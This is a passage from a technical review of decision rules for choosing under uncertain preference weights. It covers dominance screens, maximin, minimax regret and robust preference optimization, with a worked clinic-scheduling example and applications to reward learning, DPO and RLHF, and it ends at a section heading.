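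### Sets of weights and sets of probabilities

Troffaes illustrates the screens with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent. If a bet pays J(H) on heads and J(T) on tails, its expected value is

p J(H) + (1 − p) J(T).

This is the clinic's formula with the probability p in place of the weight w and the two payoffs in place of the two scores. Each screen removes one more bet. Interval dominance removes the bet that pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails, because its expected value is at most 2.30 and another bet pays 2.35 either way. Maximality removes the bet that pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, because at every probability in the range its expected value is lower than that of a bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. E-admissibility removes the sure 2.35, because it is not the best bet at any probability in the range.

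Results about sets of probabilities also hold for sets of weights, because the formulas match. Sets of probabilities are called *credal sets*, a term that *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) traces to Levi. Decision analysts have their own literature on the same tests. For example, *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) covers weights under any linear constraints and uses "potential optimality" to mean E-admissibility.

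The match between sets of probabilities and sets of weights is only formal, because different evidence narrows them. Tossing the coin a thousand times would narrow the range of probabilities for heads but not the range of weights the director might give fairness, which we could narrow by asking the director. Once the coin lands, everyone can also see which bet would have paid most, but no event shows which weight is right, and there may be no right weight. A weight also depends on the choice of scales, while a probability does not.

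Many decisions involve uncertainty about both the world and preferences. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2022) keeps information about the two separate. In its framework, one option dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every combination of a feasible probability and a feasible utility function.

In the clinic, suppose D scores 76 on patients treated if a new nurse starts on time and 56 if not, and the probability p of an on-time start lies between 0.3 and 0.9. D's lead over E is then

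−2w + (1 − w)(20p − 2).

Only the four combinations of extreme values need checking. D leads in three of them, but E leads by 0.2 points when w = 0.7 and p = 0.3, so D no longer dominates E. D would dominate E again if the director's answer lowered the top of the weight range to 0.65, or if a call to the nurse raised the lowest probability to 0.4. To identify whom to ask, the AI has to keep the set of weights separate from the set of probabilities.

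For larger problems, Jansen and colleagues solve one linear program for each corner of the set of probabilities. E-admissibility is harder to compute in this setting. The AI has to find a weight and a probability that together make an option best, and the problem is no longer linear because the formula multiplies these two unknowns. *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences* (Troffaes and Sahlin, 2017) extends swing weighting so that people can give bounds instead of exact answers, with probabilities also known only within bounds.

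### Coverage sets in reinforcement learning

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains systems whose actions earn a separate reward for each of several objectives. Wind farm operators, for example, want high power output and low turbine wear. Each policy has one value per objective, just as each clinic plan has two scores. If the weights are unknown during training, the system can learn a set of policies and leave the choice among them until later.

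The sets that researchers have named correspond to the screens above when W contains every possible weight. The *Pareto front* contains each policy for which no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. These are the maximal options when there are no data about the person. All five clinic plans are on the Pareto front, including E, which has two more points of fairness than D and was removed only because of the director's answers.

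The *convex hull* contains every policy that is best at some weight, so it corresponds to E-admissibility. A *convex coverage set* is a subset of the convex hull that contains at least one best policy for each weight. In the clinic, it consists of A, B and D. If a sixth plan had the same scores as D, the convex hull would contain both, but a coverage set would need only one.

Dropping such duplicates matters more when policies can randomise, because the convex hull is then typically infinite. According to the *Practical Guide*, a finite convex coverage set still exists if there are finitely many states and actions. Mixing its policies is enough to match any point on the Pareto front, as in the clinic's lottery. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) likewise states that with randomised policies, the Pareto front and the convex hull are the same set.

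The guide advises against taking the whole Pareto front as the default answer, because the front can take too much computation to find and may contain many policies that the user would value very little. It recommends that developers first collect what they know about the user's preferences and decide whether randomisation is acceptable, then choose which set to compute. If the user can't state a trade-off in advance, Rădulescu and colleagues would have the system show the user the coverage set and let them pick a policy from it.

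### Allowing a tolerance

C outscores D at weights above 0.667, but never by more than one point, while D outscores C by up to 14. Maximality keeps C in because of that small advantage. Dias and Clímaco (2000), in *Additive aggregation with variable interdependent parameters*, describe VIP Analysis, decision software that lets users set a tolerance for such small differences.

Sarabando and Dias define the two resulting rules with the quantity

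m(x, y) = max [V(x; w) − V(y; w)] over w in W,

the most by which x ever beats y. Given a tolerance ε, option x *quasi-dominates* option y if

m(y, x) < 0, or m(y, x) ≤ ε and m(x, y) > ε.

Option x quasi-dominates y if y always loses to x, or if y never beats x by more than the tolerance while x sometimes beats y by more than that. With a tolerance of 3 points, D quasi-dominates C and E, which leaves A, B and D. With a tolerance of 15, A quasi-dominates D, because D never beats A by more than 12 points and A beats D by up to 18. A large tolerance can therefore remove an option that is best at some feasible weights.

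Ruling out every quasi-dominated plan can even leave none to choose from. Suppose that at three corners of W, plan A is worth 6, 3 and 0 points, plan B is worth 0, 6 and 3, and plan C is worth 3, 0 and 6. With a tolerance of 4, A quasi-dominates B, B quasi-dominates C, and C quasi-dominates A, so all three are ruled out.

An option x is *quasi-optimal* if m(y, x) ≤ ε for every other option y, which means x is within ε of the best option at every weight. This is much stricter than E-admissibility, which only requires an option to be best for at least one weight. In the clinic, no plan is quasi-optimal until the tolerance ε reaches 21 points, when D qualifies. Sarabando and Dias tested both rules in simulations, with tolerances equivalent to 3 to 20 points on the clinic's scale.

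### What screening leaves

In the clinic, the strictest of the three basic screens leaves plans A, B and D. These include the two most extreme plans, so most of the original disagreement remains.

Marinescu and colleagues measured how far a few trade-offs can shrink the list in randomly generated decision problems. With 25 chance events, five decisions and two objectives, the Pareto set contained 2,344 different outcomes on average. A single trade-off cut the average to 79 and left a median of 10. Two trade-offs, which bounded the exchange rate from both sides as the director's answers do, cut the average to 33, and only one outcome remained in at least half of the runs that finished. With five objectives and 15 trade-offs, the average was 97 and the median 4. The averages with and without trade-offs cover different sets of problems, since many runs without trade-offs hit the limits on time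 or memory, but the reduction is far too large for this difference to explain.

Screening can therefore narrow the options to one when there are few objectives and the answers are informative. If the director's next answer showed that w is below 0.45, only plan A would be left. Troffaes notes that all three screens leave fewer options as the set shrinks. So if the earlier answers were right, an AI can discard E now and keep asking questions, because no later answer will bring E back.

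When several options remain, the AI should not treat them as equally good. Jansen and colleagues distinguish a strong reading of such a list, in which every option is optimal, from a weak reading, in which there is too little information to reject any of them. Only the weak reading fits A, B and D. An AI that picked between A and B at random could lose 62 points if the right weight were 0.2.

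## Choosing by the worst case: maximin over feasible weights

After screening, several plans are still open. Maximin chooses among them by comparing their worst values over the feasible set W:

choose the option x that maximises min V(x; w), taken over all w in W.

In the clinic, the worst values are 50 for C, 49 for D, 46.8 for E, 37 for A and 20 for B, so the AI picks C. If it had first screened the options by E-admissibility, it would have removed C and would now pick D. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, apply the rule to hospital planning and warn that options like C must stay among the candidates.

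With more criteria, the computer finds each option's worst value by solving the same linear program as for interval dominance. If the AI may also choose by lottery, one larger program finds the best lottery. Its unknowns are the probability p of each option and the guaranteed value t:

maximise t, subject to Σ p(x) V(x; w) ≥ t at every corner w of W,

where the sum runs over the options and the probabilities add up to 1. The clinic's feasible set has two corners, 0.2 and 0.7, which give

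82p(A) + 20p(B) + 50p(C) + 64p(D) + 54.8p(E) ≥ t and
37p(A) + 70p(B) + 50p(C) + 49p(D) + 46.8p(E) ≥ t.

The solution is the lottery that ruled out C earlier, with probability 10/13 on D and 3/13 on B. It guarantees an average of 53.8.

### The rule as a game

Maximin treats the choice as a game against an opponent who picks the weight at which the AI's plan is worth least. If the AI chooses its plan first, it can do no better than C, which is worth 50. If the opponent has to choose first, they pick the weight at which the best plan is worth least. The best plan's value falls from 82 at w = 0.2 to 53.8 at w = 0.538, then rises to 70 at w = 0.7, so the opponent picks 0.538. The AI therefore gains 3.8 points by choosing second.

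Lotteries remove this advantage. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that when W is convex and contains its boundary,

max over lotteries of (min over w) = min over w of (max over options).

In the clinic example, no plan is worth more than 53.8 at w = 0.538, so no lottery can guarantee more than that. The lottery between D and B is worth exactly 53.8 at every weight, so it gives the highest possible guarantee.

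The guarantee covers the average before the draw, not the value of the plan selected. If the draw selects B and the right weight is 0.2, the clinic gets a plan worth 20. An opponent who could choose the weight after seeing the draw would make D worth 49 and B worth 20, for an average of 42.3. The director's weight doesn't depend on the draw, so 53.8 is the correct average, but someone who cares about how this one decision turns out could still reasonably prefer C.

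### The case for the rule

The main attraction of maximin is that it guarantees a minimum value without requiring probabilities. If the right weight is between 0.2 and 0.7, plan C is worth at least 50, and no other single plan guarantees as much. The AI doesn't have to judge whether 0.2 is more likely than 0.7, which the director's answers do not reveal.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) gives the best-known axioms for the rule, applied to sets of probabilities. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because red and black can't both have a chance below one half in the second urn. Someone who judges each bet by the worst probability in a set would behave this way.

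Gilboa and Schmeidler keep several standard axioms, including completeness, and add two specific to the rule. Under *uncertainty aversion*, a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either. Under *certainty independence*, mixing two bets with the same sure payoff doesn't change which is better. They prove that a person who satisfies all the axioms ranks bets by their lowest expected utility over some convex set of probabilities.

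The theorem supports maximin over weights less directly. The set in the theorem comes from the person's own preferences and reflects how cautious they are, so the axioms don't require it to equal the set an AI builds from data. The counterpart of a sure payoff is also less clearly defined for weights. It would be a plan with the same score on every criterion, such as C with 50 and 50. The payoffs of a bet are all on one scale of utility, so "the same payoff whichever colour wins" has a clear meaning, but fairness and patients treated have separate scales, and the analyst decides where each one starts.

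### Preference robust optimization

A person's attitude to risk can be as uncertain as their weights. *Preference robust optimization* deals with this by applying maximin to a set of utility functions. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty when Preference Information is Incomplete*, consider every utility function that fits what is known about a person, such as which lotteries they prefer and whether they are risk-averse.

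Suppose the director must choose between two schedules. The steady one is certain to score 50 on patients treated. The ambitious one scores 100 with probability 0.4, 50 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.2. The analyst sets u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, so the only unknown is u(50), written y. If the director is averse to risk, the utility function is concave, so y ≥ 0.5. The director then says that they would prefer an 80 per cent chance of 100, and otherwise 0, to a sure 50, so y ≤ 0.8. The feasible set, called an *ambiguity set* in this literature, contains every y from 0.5 to 0.8.

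The analyst then solves

maximise over schedules z: min E[u(score of z)], taken over all u in the ambiguity set.

The steady schedule is worth y, which is at least 0.5. The ambitious one is worth 0.4 + 0.4y, which is at least 0.6, so it is the maximin choice.

Larger problems have one unknown for the utility of each possible outcome. Each answer is still a linear inequality in these unknowns, so the inner minimum is a linear program. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) builds its ambiguity set from such inequalities for outcomes with several attributes. Linear programming duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which the computer can solve together with the choice of z.

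Later work allows for more kinds of preferences. Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2020), in *Preference Robust Optimization with Quasi-Concave Choice Functions in Multi-Attribute Decision-Making*, assume only that the person prefers more of each attribute, that their preferences are complete and continuous, and that a mixture of two prospects is never worse than the worse of the two. Finding the worst case over this broad class could take exponentially many linear programs, but their sorting algorithm reduces this to a polynomial number. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) covers people who also distort probabilities, as cumulative prospect theory describes. A model by Vayanos and colleagues (2020) is closest to the clinic problem. It uses weighted sums of attributes and also uses the worst case to choose which questions to ask.

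### An option that is never best

Maximin picks plan C even though C falls at least 3.85 points short of the best plan at every feasible weight. C scores one point higher than D at w = 0.7 but 14 points lower at w = 0.2. The 14-point gap doesn't affect the choice because D's worst value is not at w = 0.2.

Boresta and colleagues found the same effect in a problem with realistic data. They compared eleven ways of running an emergency department, which differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The weights came from language models that played a patient, a physician or an operations manager and chose between pairs of options. For two of the roles, any weight from 0 to 1 was possible, and maximin picked an option that is not the best at any fixed weight.

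This choice depended more on how the researchers scaled the scores than on anyone's preferences. When every weight from 0 to 1 is feasible, an option's worst value is the worse of its two scores. Those scores depended on the researchers' decision to measure waiting time on a scale from 85 to 100 minutes and opening hours on a scale from 21 to 84 a week. The model used for these two roles had also mostly picked whichever option came first in the question.

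Maximin and the average weights led to different choices in ten of the study's 16 appointment-scheduling cases and five of its six emergency department cases. In one of these cases, maximin cut opening hours by 18 a week and lengthened the average wait by about a minute. This raised the weighted cost by 3.6 per cent at the average weights but lowered it by 8.6 per cent in the worst case.

Allowing lotteries over plans resolves the objection. By the minimax theorem, at the feasible weight where the best plan is worth least, the maximin lottery is worth as much as that plan, so the lottery is optimal for at least one feasible weight. If the clinic refuses lotteries, the objection still applies.

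### Where each scale starts

A more serious problem is that maximin depends on the zero point of each scale. Suppose the analyst adds 100 to every plan's score for patients treated, perhaps by counting patients whom the clinic would treat under any plan. Every plan gains 100(1 − w), so the ranking at each weight stays the same. But the gain is 80 points at w = 0.2 and only 30 at w = 0.7. Maximin switches from C to B, because most plans now do worst at w = 0.7 by an even wider margin, B is the best plan at that weight, and B is worth 100 at every weight.

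The table gives each plan's worst value under this change and two others. In the last column, the fairness scale starts at 30 and the patients-treated scale starts at 60, which were the scores of last year's plan, one the clinic can no longer run.

| Plan | Original scales | 100 added to patients treated | 100 added to fairness | Gain over last year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 67 | **102** | −2 |
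| B | 20 | **100** | 40 | −34 |
| C | **50** | 80 | 70 | −4 |
| D | 49 | 79 | 84 | **10** |
| E | 46.8 | 76.8 | 74.8 | 0.8 |

Each of the four maximal plans wins in one column, even though the plans and the director are the same in every column. Boresta and colleagues note that the result depends on the starting points, and they keep these fixed throughout their comparisons. This makes the comparisons consistent but doesn't show that the starting points are right. Regret doesn't depend on the starting points, because the added points cancel when the AI compares two plans at the same weight.

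Preference robust optimization has the same weakness. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) sets the utility of the lowest outcome to 0 and that of the highest to 1, and notes that this does not affect preferences. That is true of each utility function alone, but finding the worst case requires comparing different functions. In the schedule example, the analyst could have set u(50) = 0 and u(100) = 1 instead. Then u(0) lies between −1 and −4 for the same set of preferences. The steady schedule is worth 0 and the ambitious one −0.4 in the worst case, so the method picks the steady schedule.

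One reply is to start each scale at a baseline that means something to the people concerned, as the last column of the table does. Plan D improves on last year's plan by 10 points on each criterion, so it is 10 points better at every weight, and the director can understand that guarantee without knowing how the scales work. The choice of baseline still matters a great deal. If the baseline is a maximal plan that the clinic can keep running, keeping it gains 0, and no other plan can guarantee a gain above 0. If the clinic were running A, switching could lose 18 points with D, 32 with C and 62 with B. Maximin would therefore keep A, and it would also keep B, C or D if the clinic were running one of those.

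### Shrinking the set

Another reply is that the rule performs badly mainly when the feasible set is too large. If one more answer from the director lowered the top of the range from 0.7 to 0.65, D's worst value would rise to 50.5 and maximin would pick D over C.

When no more answers are available, an analyst can limit how far the worst case may be from a best estimate. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) do this in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* because they are concerned that preference robust optimization becomes too cautious when the ambiguity set is large. Their best estimate is a central member of the set, and the analyst decides how strongly to guard against departures from it, with different limits in different directions.

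A simple version for the clinic would shrink the range evenly around its midpoint, 0.45. Maximin picks C at the full width, D when the range is between about 87 and 20 per cent of that width, and A when it is narrower. The plan therefore depends on how much the analyst shrinks the range, and the guarantee covers only the smaller range. At half the width, for example, D is guaranteed to be worth at least 52.75 only if the right weight is no higher than 0.575.

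### Worst cases in AI training

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) is an early use of this idea in AI safety. In its test environment, a grid called Lavaland, a designer writes a reward function for a robot after considering only grass, dirt and a target. The robot then has to cross a grid that also contains lava. It infers a probability distribution over the reward functions the designer may have meant, rather than taking the written one literally. The training grid gives no evidence of lava's value, so the inferred rewards for crossing it vary widely, and a risk-averse planner goes around it. The robot avoided lava in the four versions of the test, including two in which it had no direct indicator of lava and had to work from raw observations.

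*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to compute such a cautious plan. The planner can maximise the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole trajectory, or it can measure rewards against a baseline. The worst case is therefore the lowest value, or the smallest gain over a baseline, not the largest regret. Taking the worst case state by state is more pessimistic than taking it over a whole trajectory, because a different reward function can apply at every step. In the clinic, ten weeks of D and three of B have a worst-case average of 53.8 if one weight applies throughout, but only 42.3 if the weight can change each week.

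Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, without first fitting a separate reward model. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) give each answer's estimated reward a margin of error, κ, which is larger when the data contain few comparisons involving that answer. The worst case is the estimate minus κ. An answer with an estimate of 2.0 and a margin of 0.5 counts as 1.5, so it ranks below one with an estimate of 1.8 and a margin of 0.1, which counts as 1.7.

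This opponent also acts on value, but the feasible set reflects sparse data about one reward function, not an unknown trade-off between criteria. Developers can adjust an existing model without retraining it, because the robust policy equals the ordinary DPO policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(−κ/β) and then rescaled. Here β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point.

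In a grid world with safe and risky actions, robust DPO earned a higher return than ordinary DPO (0.609 against 0.570) and violated constraints 73 per cent less. The evidence from language models is weaker. On a model with half a billion parameters, a related reweighting widened the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers, but accuracy at predicting people's preferences stayed at 58 per cent.

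**Adversarial preference distributions.** Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a language model on prompts that begin by stating the weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Since users will supply the weights later, the worst case determines which weights to use in training, not which trade-off to make. An adversary shifts a probability distribution over the weights towards those at which the model earns the lowest weighted reward. If the adversary picked only the single worst set of weights, its choice would keep changing abruptly as the model improved, so Lee and colleagues keep the distribution spread over a neighbourhood of weights.

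The method, called MAESTRO, was tested on a model with 7 billion parameters and scored by its weighted reward at the worst of 11 weight settings. The table compares MAESTRO with Bone Soups, which merges several separately trained models and scored highest of the four other methods on this measure.

| Criteria | MAESTRO, worst weighted reward | Bone Soups, worst weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | 0.760 | 0.407 |
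| Humorous and helpful | 1.084 | 0.665 |
| Good and faithful summaries | −0.282 | −0.184 |

MAESTRO ranked fourth of the five methods on summaries. Lee and colleagues explain that the two reward models for that task barely conflict, so an adversary has little to exploit. Training took about 9 GPU hours, less than half the time of any other method whose training time they compared.

In the paper's objective, the adversary picks the weights that give the lowest value. The training updates instead use a substitute that compares each reward with others in the same batch, so that a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate. Lee and colleagues describe this as a heuristic. Choosing weights by lowest value can direct training to weights where there is nothing left to improve. Even if the clinic's AI knew w and always picked the best plan for it, the adversary would still settle on w = 0.538, because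 the best plan there is worth only 53.8. In the experiments, rewards were also much lower near equal weights than at the extremes, and the adversary concentrated on near-equal weights.

### When the weights belong to different people

The worst case means something different if the nurses hold w = 0.7 and the finance office holds w = 0.2. Each plan's worst value is then its value to the group it serves worse, and maximin becomes a principle of fairness that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Including the weights between 0.2 and 0.7 doesn't change the result, because every plan's value is lowest at one end of the range. If the range instead describes one director whose weight is unknown, there is no worst-off group, and maximin is only a form of caution.

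In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply this principle to language models and credit it to social choice theory. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons and trains the language model to score well on it. The researchers instead sort people into groups with similar preferences and fit a reward model for each group. At every training step, they update the language model to raise expected reward for the group where it is currently lowest, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. They judge the worst case by expected reward rather than regret.

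In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated users with conflicting tastes. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

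Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. On one of three datasets, the results were:

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The minority's gain over ten-to-one training was larger, about 15 points here and 10 on each of the other two datasets. *MPO* (2025) points to practical drawbacks, since balancing competing objectives can make training unstable and every group needs its own reward model.

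The arbitrary zero point is also a problem here. Reward models of this kind learn only from the difference in reward between two answers, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would fit the data equally well. But that group would then look better off, and training would focus on the others. Maximin is therefore a fairness principle only if the same reward means the same level of well-being for each group. Measuring each group's gain over the original model would remove the arbitrary constant, but equal gains would still have to mean the same improvement in well-being for each group.

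Even if the values are comparable, the principle is demanding. Choosing C over D gives the nurses one more point (50 instead of 49) and the finance office 14 fewer. Maximin selects C whether the clinic employs two nurses or two hundred.

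## Choosing by worst regret

Maximin picked plan C over plan D to gain one point at w = 0.7, even though C is 14 points behind at w = 0.2. Minimax regret takes those 14 points into account, because it compares each option with the best one at the same weight:

R(x; w) = max V(y; w) − V(x; w), with the maximum taken over all options y.

This is the *regret* of option x at weight w. The *maximum regret* of x is the largest value of R(x; w) over the feasible set W, and the rule is to

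choose the option x that minimises max R(x; w), taken over all w in W.

In the clinic, plan A is best at w = 0.2, where it is worth 82, and plan B is best at w = 0.7, where it is worth 70.

| Plan | Regret at w = 0.2 | Regret at w = 0.7 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| B | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| C | 32 | 20 | 32 |
| D | 18 | 21 | **21** |
| E | 27.2 | 23.2 | 27.2 |

D has the smallest maximum regret, so the AI picks D. As with the gaps between plans, checking the two ends of the range is enough.

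### What the figure promises

If the right weight is between 0.2 and 0.7, no other plan can beat D by more than 21 points. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of maximum regret as a compensation bill. If the AI had to make up any shortfall caused by its choice, it would owe at most 21 points. This limit only compares D with the other plans, and D itself may be worth as little as 49. A clinic that finds 21 points too much to risk could take that as a reason to hand the decision to the director.

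For a list of options, the computer solves the same linear programs as for maximality. For each rival y, it finds the largest amount by which y can beat x. The maximum regret of x is the largest of these amounts.

Manski notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. For example, they agree when the best option has the same value at every feasible weight, because any option's regret is then a constant minus its value.

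In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain why planners of energy systems and flood defences often prefer choosing by worst regret to using maximin. Suppose every plan does badly in one disaster scenario, and the plans differ only slightly there. Maximin would choose the plan that does least badly in the disaster, even if that plan gave up large gains in every other scenario. Under worst regret, the disaster has little influence because every plan's regret there is small.

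Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, whose costs were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimised the worst cost and 0.329 when they minimised the worst regret. Minimising the average cost directly would give 0.325, so minimising the worst regret avoided most of the extra cost without using the probabilities. However, the scenarios in this test were equally likely, which may not be true of the two ends of a range of weights.

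**The unit of regret.** Regret doesn't depend on where each scale starts, but it does depend on the unit in which the AI compares losses at different weights. So far, the weights have added up to 1. The AI could instead measure everything in points of patients treated, by giving that criterion a weight of 1 and fairness a weight of w/(1 − w). This divides every value by 1 − w, so the ranking of options at each weight stays the same, but losses at w = 0.7 grow more than losses at w = 0.2. If the AI measures in points of fairness, losses at w = 0.2 grow more.

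| Plan | Maximum regret, weights add to 1 | In points of patients treated | In points of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 110 | **47.1** |
| B | 62 | 77.5 | 310 |
| C | 32 | **66.7** | 160 |
| D | **21** | 70 | 90 |
| E | 27.2 | 77.3 | 136 |

The director's answers give no reason to prefer one unit over another. Maximin has the same problem. If the clinic has a natural unit for losses, such as patients per month, the AI should choose it before anyone sees the results.

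### Policies with many steps

Five plans are easy to compare, but an AI that acts over many steps has far more policies to choose from. With five actions available in each of 20 states, there are about 95 trillion policies, even without counting those that randomise. Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* shows how to find a minimax regret policy without listing every policy.

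They describe a policy by a list f of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. If r lists the rewards, the policy is worth r · f, the sum of each reward times its frequency. The task is then to

minimise δ over policies f, subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every policy g and every feasible reward r.

The constraints are too numerous to write down, so the computer generates them as needed. A *master problem* finds the policy with the smallest δ under the constraints generated so far. A *subproblem* then finds the feasible reward and rival policy for which this policy falls furthest short. If the shortfall is larger than δ, the computer adds a constraint for that pair and solves the master problem again. If it equals δ, the policy is optimal.

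In the clinic, where plans replace policies and weights replace rewards, the method takes three rounds. The first round has no constraints, so the master problem may return any plan, say A.

| Round | Plan from the master problem | Regret under constraints so far | True maximum regret | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 33 | B at w = 0.7 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 62 | A at w = 0.2 |
| 3 | D | 21 | 21 | None |

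The master problem gives a lower bound on the true minimax regret and the subproblem gives an upper bound, so a developer can stop early once the two are close. Regan and Boutilier also use the solution to choose which question to ask next.

The master problem is a linear program, but the subproblem is much harder because solving it means choosing the rival's action in every state. Working one time step at a time would be simpler, but it would let the adversary use a different reward function at each step.

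### Hardness and approximations

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) reports that Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding a minimax regret policy is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain. A polynomial-time method for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. NP-hardness alone does not show that exponential time is needed, since the best method might take more than polynomial but less than exponential time. Many practical cases may also be easier than the worst ones.

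One approximation lets the rival in the subproblem take fractions of actions, which turns the subproblem into a linear program. Regan and Boutilier found its answers close to optimal in practice. But the method may underestimate the maximum regret, so the figure it gives is not a guaranteed upper bound. A developer who wants to quote a guaranteed bound should solve the exact subproblem for the final policy.

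Another approach is to list the policies that are best for some feasible reward function. The rival is always one of these policies, which makes it E-admissible. With the list, a computer can solve the subproblem by solving one small linear program for each policy. The list is short when few reward parameters are unknown. In random problems with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found an average of two such policies with two reward parameters, which took about a second, and 6,116 with eight, which took more than 22 hours.

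A partial list of policies is often enough. If leaving policies out lowers the best achievable value by at most ε for every feasible reward, the maximum regret of the resulting policy is within 2ε of the minimum. In problems with 256 states, a list of 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. Building the list took under two hours, and computing the regret then took under half a second.

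Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, build the list by moving between neighbouring regions of the feasible set. In the clinic, their method would start where A is best, cross into D's region at w = 0.5 and reach B's at w = 0.538. It was often orders of magnitude faster than the earlier method, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies on the list, and the list can still be very long.

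### Different tasks, different losses

An AI may need a reward function for tasks other than choosing a policy, such as imitating someone or estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. Lazzati and Metelli extend the minimax approach to such tasks. They pair the feasible set F, which contains the reward functions consistent with the feedback, with an *application*. An application consists of the possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad output x is if r is the true reward function.

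The AI then solves

minimise over x: max L(r, x), taken over all r in F.

If the output is a policy and the loss is how much less value it achieves than the best policy, this is minimax regret. For imitation, the loss is the difference in value between the AI's policy and the one it imitates. When the AI estimates a preference, the loss is the error in its estimate of the difference in value.

The *uninformativeness* of feedback for an application is the smallest worst-case loss achievable with that feedback. The same feedback can be good enough for one application and not for another. The director's two answers have an uninformativeness of 21 points for choosing one of the clinic's plans, but only 3.5 points for estimating how far D is ahead of E. The lead is between 2.2 and 9.2 points, so an estimate of 5.7 can be wrong by at most 3.5.

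When the task is to output a reward function, the best output may lie outside the feasible set. Suppose the only possible weights are the finance office's 0.2 and the nurses' 0.7, and the loss is the distance from the right weight. The estimate with the smallest worst-case loss is 0.45, which neither side holds.

Measuring the loss also avoids a drawback of the earlier test by Skalse and colleagues, which checks whether every feasible reward function leads to the same best policy. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two feasible reward functions. One gives action 1 a reward of 1 and action 2 a reward of 0. The other gives them 1 − Δ and 1. The best action differs, but action 1 never loses more than Δ, so the ambiguity hardly matters when Δ is small. The equal mixture of the two actions that they recommend as the robust choice can't be right for small Δ, because it loses 0.5 under the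 first reward function. The best mixture takes action 2 with probability Δ/(1 + Δ). With Δ = 0.1, that is about 9 per cent of the time, and the maximum regret falls from 0.1 to 0.091.

**Rob-ReL.** Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles only the task of estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate from data how often each policy visits each state and takes each action, and how the environments behave in which people gave demonstrations.
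2. Find the lowest difference in value, m, that any feasible reward function gives. The program repeatedly adjusts the reward function, with penalties for breaking the constraints.
3. Find the highest difference, M, in the same way.
4. Output the midpoint, (M + m)/2, with a worst-case error of (M − m)/2.

With high probability, the error is at most the uninformativeness plus a chosen margin ε. The data required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though halving ε takes about four times as much data. The proof assumes that some reward function satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

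In the experiment, a driver on a three-lane road can pass a ball, a square or a triangle. Alice, a simulated person, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and always steering right is worth 0.39 more to her than always steering left. The algorithm estimated this difference from one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Differences from −0.62 to 1.02 were consistent with this feedback, so it output the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

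The actual error was only 0.19, but the interval includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't establish which policy Alice prefers. An AI that reported only the estimate of 0.2 would hide this uncertainty. The experiment also used the exact policies and environments, so it didn't test the estimation in step 1.

### Regret in training from human feedback

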